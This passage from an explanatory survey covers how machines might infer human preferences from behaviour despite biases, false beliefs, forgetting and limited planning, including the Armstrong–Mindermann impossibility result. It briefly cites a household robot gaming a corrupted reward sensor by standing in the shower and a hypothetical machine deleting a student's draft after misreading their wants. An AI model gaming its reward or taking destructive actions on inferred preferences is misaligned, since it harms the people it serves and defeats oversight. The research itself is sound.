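where U is the utility and a′ is the next action the person expects to take. The two types differ only in how the person predicts a′. A naive agent predicts it with delay d + 1, as if later rewards will always look as distant as they do today. A sophisticated agent predicts it with the delay reset to 0, which is how they will actually decide when the time comes.

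The observer applies Bayes' rule to all five unknowns at once. Evans and colleagues gave each an independent uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid and computed the probability of the observed steps at every grid point. They wrote the agent as a short program, so adding another bias means changing some lines of the program but not the inference procedure.

The inference leaves two explanations for Alice's walk. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and slightly prefers the café to the donut shop. Beth's detour makes sense only if her preference for the café and her impatience are balanced. If she liked the café far more than the donut, she could have walked past the shop without giving in.

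Steinhardt and Evans apply the same approach to a longer record of behaviour. They imagine someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes rationality with random error is very confident that this person cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work, while an observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength never becomes confident of that.

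### The experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences are sensible by comparing them with people's. They assumed that people are good at judging each other's preferences in familiar settings.

In Experiment 1, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's detour. They knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

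Experiment 2 removed the background information. The participants, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories that correspond to parts of the model. In both cases the participants and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, but temptation no longer came first. People more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop or preferred the farther one, and that Beth was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The model also favoured false beliefs and plain preferences, because temptation explains these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. So a single walk is weak evidence of a bias unless the observer already knows something about the person.

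In Experiment 3, 50 participants saw the same person eat at the donut shop in two episodes and take Beth's detour to the café in a third. When asked which place the person preferred, 54% chose the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency favoured the donut shop and had to treat the detour as noise.

The majority in Experiment 3 is small, and the margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. The result still counts against the idea that people simply tally choices, because a judge who did so would have answered "donut", and about half the judges didn't. None of the experiments shows that the judges were right, because the walkers were fictional and nobody could ask them what they preferred. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work.

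### What remains ambiguous when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate prove that even if an observer knows for certain that a person is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the person's behaviour still leaves their reward function too ambiguous for some of the most important purposes.

In their example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home, and after buying one can exercise or go home. Exercise is unpleasant, but its benefits arrive one step later. The first column below has Skalse and Abate's numbers, and the second describes a different person who behaves the same way.

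| | Reluctant exerciser | Membership collector |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 0 |
| After-effects of exercise | +30 | −2 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the reluctant exerciser values buying and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so they buy a membership. Once they are at the gym, the same exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The collector likes having a membership and doesn't intend to use it. For the collector, too, buying is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less. Since the Boltzmann rule depends only on these differences, both people have the same probability of making each choice, even if their choices are noisy.

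An assistant that counts later rewards as fully as present ones should treat the two people differently. Exercising brings the reluctant exerciser a total of 13, so the assistant should encourage them to stay. The collector is better off going home, with a total of +1 instead of −1. Skalse and Abate show that a similar pair exists for any reward function in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, whenever the person and the assistant discount the first step of delay differently. This is the hyperbolic counterpart of potential shaping. It is a more serious problem here, because the point of modelling the bias was to work out what the person would choose without it.

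The example also shows how much behaviour depends on the agent's type. A sophisticated agent with the reluctant exerciser's rewards would foresee going home and wouldn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. They don't try to settle which of the three describes people best.

### False beliefs about the world and about machines

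In the model of Evans and colleagues, a person's beliefs are probabilities, revised by Bayes' rule as the person sees more. The observer infers these beliefs together with the utilities, so each inference depends on the other. If Beth strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, her route makes most sense if she also likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she likes them. The observer must know the map, which places are really open and what the person can see along the way. According to Rawat and Rust, cognitive scientists have developed a similar approach, the Bayesian theory of mind, which treats people as planners who may act on false beliefs.

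False beliefs also affect the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a person who compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer, safer road. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth +1, falling off is worth −1 and the safe road is worth 0. Someone who expects the car to fall more than half the time will choose the safe clip, even if they want a faster journey. An observer who assumes that this person trusts the car to drive perfectly will wrongly infer that they dislike the fast road.

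Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the reward in the Boltzmann rule with each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average action in that situation, assuming the agent follows the policy the person believes it will. They prove that if the person misjudges the value of one action by delta, the trained agent loses at most delta / (1 − gamma) in expected reward, or ten times delta when gamma = 0.9. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and an agent that can learn a separate action for every situation.

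In one study, one group of participants watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 participants. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed detectably from the one without a video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the participants compared the same kinds of clips, and their answers depended on which video of the car's abilities they had seen.

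The method doesn't infer what the person believes about the car. Anyone who wants to recover the reward from the comparisons must already know that belief or try to correct it, for instance by showing people representative examples of the agent's behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) use an explicit model of an evaluator's beliefs to interpret the evaluator's feedback, and work out what ambiguity remains. Because the exact beliefs are hard to know, they define a weaker requirement, *covering*, and suggest using large pretrained AI models to build suitable belief models.

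### Imperfect memory

People can also have false beliefs because they forget things. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. In their test, the person can look at an object in a side room of a T-shaped maze and must then walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, the person forgets each sighting of the object with probability theta. With theta = 0.4, the person still remembers a single sighting after three steps only about 22% of the time (0.6³).

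The simulated people adapt to how well they remember. With perfect memory, they look once and go to the correct arm. At theta = 0.4 they look several times before leaving, and at 0.7 they forget on the way and go back to check. At theta = 1 they skip the side room and guess. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that such a person doesn't care which arm they reach.

The observer in this model sees the person's actions and what the person could see, and infers both theta and what the person currently remembers. It keeps many guesses about theta, simulates several possible memories for each, and gives more weight to the guesses under which the latest action was likely. In simulations, the average error in theta fell by 90% within 45 steps. Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had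 seen, and told the most forgetful where to go.

But the observer must know the maze, how memory fails and what the person is trying to do. The method infers a person's limits from known goals, so it solves only part of the problem of inferring preferences. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on simulated people who forget exactly as the model assumes, and they acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated.

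### Limited planning

Even with true beliefs and a good memory, people rarely work out a whole plan before they start. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little, acts and then plans again. The simulated person searches for a plan until they reach a randomly drawn limit, follows the most promising partial plan found so far, and resumes planning when it ends or something unexpected happens.

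The difference from Boltzmann noise is clear when a person fails. In one of their puzzles, a person has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. In one run, the person uses a key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, without noticing that they needed to collect two other keys first, and never gets the gem. The observer can still infer that they wanted it, because using the key was a reasonable step for someone who hadn't planned further ahead.

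The observer infers the goal and the current partial plan together. It keeps a set of guesses about both, extends each guessed plan only when new actions require it, and drops guesses that predict badly. Over ten runs, its conclusions had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgement of eight people, compared with 0.51 for an observer that assumed Boltzmann noise. In one run the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem after the person had turned back, because under its noise assumption people are fairly likely to undo their own steps by accident.

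The observer needs a complete model of the puzzle, a short list of possible goals (between 3 and 20 in the tests) and a description of how the person searches. Tan and colleagues tested the observer when that description was wrong. Three quarters of the way through puzzles solved by five real people, the observer ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases for the gem puzzle and 73% for a word puzzle. When simulated people solved the word puzzle using a cruder rule of thumb than the observer assumed, the observer's success rate fell from 87% to 43%.

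### An open-ended list

The main objection to this programme is that nobody has a complete list of human biases. The models above cover impatience, false beliefs, forgetting and short plans, but not the effects of wording, the order of options or other people's opinions. They also miss many cases of the biases they do cover. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. A standard model of belief handles this badly because people forget some strings of characters and not others, and an observer might infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called specifying all of the human biases "kind of rough". Because of that difficulty, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) studies whether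 a program could learn the biases from data instead.

The model also has to specify how strong each bias is. For a general k, Alice's walk to the café and her giving in at the door imply that the café is worth between (1 + 4k) / (1 + 3k) and 1 + k times the donut. With k = 0.25 the range is 1.14 to 1.25, and with k = 3 it is 1.3 to 4. Other biases need several numbers. *From Observation to Intervention* models confirmation bias with three constants, one for how far people discount disappointing results and two for how completely near-certainty suppresses them.

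An observer can try to infer the sizes of the biases from behaviour, as Evans and colleagues do with k. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also selects environments in which people's behaviour will reveal the limits on their planning. Adding biases makes the policy model more realistic, but each bias of unknown size makes the inference less certain because it adds possible explanations for the same record. Participants in Experiment 2, for example, explained one walk by ignorance, taste or temptation.

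Defenders of the approach reply that the list of biases doesn't have to be complete. In a note introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Shah grants that a handwritten model of human biases will probably be incomplete and inaccurate. He still expects it to do better than a model that assumes people act optimally, and researchers can improve it as they notice where it fails. But Steinhardt shows that a model with the wrong structure can predict choices well and still misrepresent the preferences behind them.

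The reply works in Alice's case. If an observer knows that she set out for the café but assumes a k of 0.25 or 3 when the true value is 1, the observer may misjudge how much she prefers the café but will still conclude that she prefers it. An observer who leaves out discounting and goes by where she ate will wrongly conclude that she prefers donuts.

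## The view that behaviour alone can never settle it

In every model so far, the observer has decided in advance why a person's actions might not match their wants: random error, impatience, false beliefs or a poor memory. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without such a decision, even a complete record of behaviour would reveal nothing about what the person wants. They also maintain, partly by proof and partly by argument, that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation fails.

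### A complete record of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to every action, which is more than any real observer could know. They also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the policy gives one definite action for each situation. The observer can predict everything the person will do, including how they would answer any question, so watching them for longer adds nothing. The observer must still choose how to decompose the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. The pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

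Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Observed behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce the behaviour.

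Excluding planners that ignore wants, on the grounds that they are hardly planners, still doesn't let an observer infer the reward function from behaviour. For any reward function R, we can define a planner that produces the observed policy π when given R and behaves optimally for every other reward function. This planner responds to wants in almost every case, yet R remains compatible with the observed policy. An observer may find this planner absurd too, but that judgement rests on a view of how people work that the record of behaviour doesn't supply.

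This ambiguity also differs from the ones economists and machine-learning researchers already knew about. According to Rawat and Rust, proofs that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together date back to the 1990s, but the person in those proofs is still an optimiser. Observing such a person in a wide enough range of environments can remove much of the ambiguity. Observing more environments doesn't help here, because the planner itself is unknown.

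### Tea in the morning and a phone at night

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee every morning and scrolling on their phone over sleep every night. Many people would guess that this person likes tea and would be better off asleep. If we decompose that guess into rewards and a planner, tea and sleep are worth 1, and coffee and the phone are worth 0. The planner picks the better drink in the morning but picks the phone at night out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

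Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other decompositions, which they call *degenerate*, using only the policy:

- The *indifferent* planner follows the policy regardless of the rewards, and every reward is zero. This person wants nothing and drinks tea anyway.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
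- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does. This person hates everything they do and always chooses what they hate.

Reversing the signs in a sensible decomposition also gives one that fits the same behaviour. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel. Reversing the habit decomposition gives someone who prefers coffee but always picks the worse drink, and who prefers scrolling to sleep but would reach for the phone from habit anyway.

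The table shows what a machine should do if it could make the drink and put the phone away, and how much reward the person loses each day without its help.

| Decomposition | Tea / coffee | Phone / sleep | What a helpful machine does | Person's daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | makes tea, puts the phone away | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | anything | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | makes tea, leaves the phone | 0 |
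| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | makes coffee, puts the phone away | 2 |
| Habit, reversed | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | makes coffee, leaves the phone | 1 |

All five decompositions predict tea and the phone every day. Apart from the indifferent one, each calls for a different one of the four combinations of drink and bedtime.

### What a machine risks by guessing

A machine that can't tell which row is true might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. There is a limit to how well this can work. Let m be the machine's policy and V(m) the total reward it collects if the true reward function is R. Write "best" and "worst" for the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect under R. Then

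regret if R is true = best − V(m),

regret if −R is true = V(m) − worst.

The second line follows because reversing every reward turns the worst policy into the best. Adding the two lines cancels V(m) and leaves best − worst, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half of that difference. This holds for the R with the largest difference. Therefore, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have.

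In the tea example, a machine that makes coffee for someone who values tea at +1 and coffee at −1 loses 2. It can lose another 2 at night, so the greatest possible regret is 4 a day. A machine that decides by coin toss loses an average of 1 per decision, or 2 a day, under the most extreme rewards. No policy has a better worst case, so the cautious choice is to ignore the person's behaviour altogether.

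Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this bound for machines with faulty reward sensors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If there are no limits on how sensors can fail, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behaviour as a signal of wants that the planner distorts. One of their three reviewers for NeurIPS 2018 saw little novelty in this step and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead.

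Later work reaches the same figure of one half from other starting points. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures regret as a share of the attainable reward and doesn't require every reward function to be possible, only a sufficiently varied set. For example, if the true reward might be for being in either of two places, an agent can do no better than alternate between them and lose half the attainable reward. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that produce the same record but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the record chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right actions sum to at most one, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however long the record.

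These are worst cases, so they don't show that a machine will usually do badly. An observer who is 99% sure that the habit row is correct can make tea, put the phone away and expect to lose very little. But, as with the donut eater, that confidence has to come from the prior over planners.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Results of this kind, which computer scientists call *no free lunch* theorems, seldom cause trouble in practice. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8 under some rule, but most people expect 10 because it follows from a simple rule. An observer might hope to infer preferences in the same way, by choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour. It seems simpler to suppose that someone likes tea and has a bad habit at night than that they systematically pursue what they hate.

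Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A common way to turn this into a prior is to halve the probability for every extra bit of program. They then show how to convert any compatible pair into the degenerate ones with a few extra instructions:

1. Run the planner on the reward function, which gives the policy.
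2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that returns this policy whatever its input, and attach a reward of zero.
3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and attach a planner that picks the largest number.
4. For the anti-greedy pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy pair.

In most programming languages, a short loop can pick the largest number. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if c bits are enough for each of these conversions and for reversing the signs of any pair. They call it simply "reasonable" if that c seems intuitively small.

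Adding the conversion instructions to the shortest program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour gives a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair therefore has a program at most c bits longer than that of the simplest pair that fits (Proposition 7). The program lengths for a sensible pair and the same pair with its signs reversed also differ by at most c bits, because the same short operation converts either one into the other (Proposition 8).

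The reversal is a problem for anyone who relies on simplicity. If the language needed five extra bits for the minus signs, the prior would favour the sensible pair by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and an observer choosing between the two would be 97% sure of it. But that confidence would come from a detail of notation. In a language with equally short commands for "largest" and "smallest", the prior might favour neither pair.

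Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is far from it. The sensible pair might be the shortest description of the person's behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and a gap of only 20 bits would make each of them about a million times less probable than the sensible one. To conclude that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

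### Is the sensible decomposition complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann state this further claim as Conjecture 9 but don't prove it. They call a decomposition "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, a property nobody has formally defined. They say a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, since a program could then search for the pair that best satisfied it.

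They first argue that a sensible decomposition must contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A decomposition must include this bias and also imply how strong it is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair determines how large a mistake the person is making in every situation. In the tea example, it gives a loss of 0 in the morning and 1 at night. The degenerate pairs give the same loss everywhere, 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 per decision for the anti-greedy one, so they don't show where the person goes wrong.

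Human behaviour is also complex, so whether the sensible pair is the simplest depends on how much the list of mistakes adds to the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program already contains separate parts for what the person values and how they choose, the list adds almost nothing, and the sensible pair may be the simplest. If the program has no such division, the list makes the sensible pair longer by roughly the length of the list.

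Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the list is extra information because judgements of rationality vary so much. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. A particular decomposition would thus reflect the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it, none of which follows from the observed person's behaviour. This variation is good evidence that people don't all use one standard, but weaker evidence about program length, since several standards could each be short.

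Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a general account of human rationality without finding a simple one. They call this indicative but not a proof. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, but few of them conclude that the laws must be complicated.

The reviewer who had questioned the novelty of the regret result also objected to the draft's assumption that the information about mistakes would add more than a fixed multiple of a constant to the length of the program. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, and asked for an upper limit on the constant, because the result means little if the constant is large. The reviewer found the explanation of the assumption in the reply to the reviews convincing and raised the paper's score. The later version presents the claim as a conjecture, but still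 gives no numerical value for c.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language that makes the sensible decomposition by far the simplest. For example, the single character "0" could stand for that decomposition, while every other one takes a million characters. But reversing two signs would then also take about a million characters, so the language isn't c-reasonable for any small c. Its designer would also need to know the sensible decomposition beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

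Counting running time as well as length doesn't help against the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once, and it doesn't necessarily help against the greedy pair. The greedy planner seems slow because it checks the reward for every available action, and each check runs the whole policy, so ten options take ten runs instead of one. But if the planner can read the reward function's code, it can detect that the code is the policy in a wrapper and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of this for two standard measures that combine length and time.

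Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then mix them. The tea drinker might follow a fixed routine in the morning, with all drinks worth zero, and greedily maximise a reward for scrolling at night. If a person faced many more situations, the observer could divide them up in this way to split the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler than such a mixture.

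In practice, machine-learning programs don't compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. They use *regularisation*, techniques that penalise complicated models during training. Shah discusses this difference in a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument. Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, but takes it as a sign that regularisation would fail too. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann objected that existing methods perform well enough, with some guarantees, even though they don't recover the true reward function. That defends methods that only have to match a competent person, but not a machine that must decide whether to put the phone away. The same reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims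 about human behaviour but included no experiments with people.

Scientists often tolerate rival theories that no observation can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to know whether the angels exist to calculate an orbit, because both theories give the same answer. Rival explanations of a person's preferences also agree on every prediction, but a machine will act very differently depending on which one it adopts. A comment on the post gives two examples. A machine might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every day would prefer not to and is making a mistake. It might equally conclude that someone who has never taken heroin is making a mistake, because after trying it they would behave as though they wanted it.

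### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that nobody can derive what *ought* to be from what *is* without an additional premise. In their comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is", the person's reward function is the "ought", and the missing premise is an assumption about the planner.

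The comparison fits some ideas of preference better than others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats a person's values as psychological facts. On that account, inferring wants from behaviour is a step from one kind of fact to another, not from "is" to "ought", though it may be impossible from behaviour alone. Philosophers have studied this inference as *radical interpretation*, the problem of working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of someone about whom the interpreter initially knows nothing. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Donald Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Theorem 1 applies most directly to Davidson's version.

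Hume's gap is clearer when a reward function also has to show which of a person's actions are mistakes, because calling the nightly scrolling a mistake evaluates it as well as describing it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to every method that learns values from data. Someone who chooses one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment or a passing whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what a machine will do later. The paper argues that more data about choices can't show which choices ought to count. It also objects that assuming a utility function can represent what people value is already a normative position. That objection also applies to Armstrong and Mindermann's own set-up, in which every candidate explanation contains a reward function.

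*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies Hume's is-ought gap to a different question, that of what machines ought to do. This question would remain even if an observer knew exactly what everyone wanted. A premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences" would formally bridge the gap, but the paper rejects it because people regularly behave badly, for instance by cheating a little.

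### How people manage to read each other

People routinely judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. This agreement needs an explanation if behaviour reveals so little. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone.

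Armstrong develops this reply in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, answering a reader who thought that simplicity might still distinguish a real person competently pursuing good outcomes from one incompetently pursuing bad ones. He denies that a person's preferences are a fact about them in the way their height is. Attributing preferences is a *stance*, a way of interpreting someone for a purpose. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how people predict a chess program or an animal by treating it as a rational agent with goals. Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people an "empathy machine", which models other people's goals with the same machinery that produces one's own. The stance feels natural because everyone takes it, and it makes predictions easier for anyone who already has the machinery. People have also applied it to the weather, and concluded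 that a god was angry. He argues that a machine without this machinery could predict human behaviour perfectly and "would not be wrong" to conclude that people are fully rational.

De Font-Reaulx gives a more optimistic account of the same skill. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer this from other things the cousin probably wants, such as staying healthy. On his account, an outcome's value to a person is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes they care about. If sleeping raises the tea drinker's chance of feeling rested from 40% to 90%, and feeling rested is worth 1 more to them than feeling tired, then sleep gains 0.5 in value. An observer who knows the tea drinker wants to feel rested can therefore infer that they have a reason to put the phone away,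 even if they never put it away.

This method can use a few known wants to infer what a person would want in many situations they have never faced. It still needs some wants to begin with, and it assumes that people value the means to their ends. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the scorpion example doesn't contradict the theorem. But it does suggest that a few assumptions can support many inferences about preferences. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they believe smoking is harmless.

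### How many assumptions are enough?

*Normative assumptions need not be complex* defines a normative assumption more broadly, as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. On this definition, the earlier views rely on normative assumptions too, including a positive beta in the Boltzmann rule, a list of biases, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumption that a learner's average regret shrinks over time.

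An assumption can also be much simpler than the reward function it picks out. The post imagines a short program that scans an agent's code for a component that assigns rewards and another that chooses actions on the basis of those rewards. If it finds both, it returns the reward component, however long that is. On a human brain this program would find nothing and return zero. A version that worked on people would need assumptions about how people work, but Armstrong sees no reason why it would have to be as complex as human wants themselves. (The poker example in his paper with Mindermann depends on the same kind of look inside.)

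Some readers think a few obvious assumptions would be enough. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* described picking up a knife in the kitchen and using it to make a sandwich rather than to injure themselves. If people tend to do what they want, which the commenter considers easy to grant, this choice seems to rule out every reward function on which the commenter wanted to be hurt. The commenter argues that a large set of such examples would rule out most of the dangerous reward functions, so the need for assumptions is not a strong argument against IRL.

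Armstrong replied that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but that an enormous number of wrong ones remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all would in effect mean writing the right reward function by hand. He also said he wanted to make IRL work, not abandon it. Another commenter added that it is hard to know whether the assumptions are always correct and when there are enough of them. Even the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want could fail. If human actions were making a terrible future more likely without anyone realising it, a machine that relied on this assumption might infer that people wanted that future.

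*Reward learning summary* proposes an "evolutionary prior", which makes a planner more probable if it would collect a high average reward across randomly chosen reward functions. This is a plausible assumption because creatures with bad planners tend not to survive. In the tea example, if the reward for each drink and each bedtime activity is drawn at random between −1 and 1, the greedy planner averages 1/3 per decision, the anti-greedy planner −1/3 and the indifferent planner 0. The planner with the bedtime habit averages 1/3 in the morning and 0 at night, or 1/6 overall. The prior therefore makes it less likely that the person wants nothing or pursues what they hate. But it also ranks the greedy planner above the one with the habit, which favours the conclusion that the person is scrolling because they want to.

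## The view that the decision process can be learned from data

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer needs assumptions about the planner, but it doesn't show that someone has to specify each of the planner's biases by hand. Supporters of learning the decision process hope that a few weak assumptions are enough, and that a flexible model can learn the rest of the planner from behaviour.

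Shah and colleagues motivate the idea with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer that accounts for only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

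### Three assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The observer can then look for one planner that explains many tasks, with a separate reward function for each. The assumption rules out explanations in which the person pursues rewards in one maze and avoids them in the next. It also counts against planners that ignore rewards, because producing every policy from the map alone would take a complicated planner, and the training penalises complexity.

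This assumption still allows a reward with the sign reversed. Suppose someone walks to the best square in each of 8,000 mazes. An observer can explain every walk with a planner that heads for the highest reward, or with one that heads for the lowest reward if the sign of every reward is also reversed. The second explanation is just as simple and consistent across mazes, but a machine that maximised the reversed rewards would go to the squares the person likes least.

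To exclude the reversal, Shah and colleagues add one of two assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out someone who always heads for the worst square. This is weaker than Boltzmann rationality because it allows small systematic errors as well as random ones. The second is that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. If the person is known to want a prize in a maze and walks to it, they aren't a reward avoider. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since they add information that behaviour doesn't contain.

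### A planner that a program can adjust

To learn a planner, a program needs a family of planners that it can adjust gradually. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (2016).

Value iteration is a standard way to compute a plan. In a maze, it starts by giving every square a value of zero. In each round, it considers every possible move from each square and adds the square's reward to the average value of the places where the move might end. The largest result becomes the square's new value. After ten rounds, each value reflects rewards up to nine steps away.

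On a grid, moves lead only to neighbouring squares, so each round of value iteration applies the same small table of weights around every square and then takes a maximum. Image-recognition networks use the same two operations. A value iteration network therefore represents the rounds as stacked layers and learns the weights from data. Depending on the weights, it can plan well or imitate, for example, someone who misjudges how often a move fails.

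The network is *differentiable*, which means that a program can calculate how a tiny change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. It does this by *backpropagation*, working backwards from the prediction through the layers. This allows three operations:

1. Train the planner: hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the predictions match the person's actions.
2. Infer the reward: hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until the predictions match.
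3. Train jointly: adjust both at once.

A planner with a single weight, w, shows how these differ. It is the Boltzmann rule from the donut example, with w in place of beta. Suppose the observer knows the person values $2 at exactly 1 unit more than $1, and sees them pick the $2 in 88% of trials. Training the planner on these trials gives w = 2. Holding w at 2 and adjusting d until the predicted share of donuts reaches 70% gives d = 0.42.

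Without the money trials, the observer has to train w and d jointly, and any pair with w × d = 0.85 fits. Small adjustments starting from w = 1 and d = 0 lead to about w = 1.22 and d = 0.70, while those starting from w = −1 and d = 0 lead to about w = −1.22 and d = −0.70. The observer's conclusion about whether the person likes donuts therefore depends entirely on the starting point.

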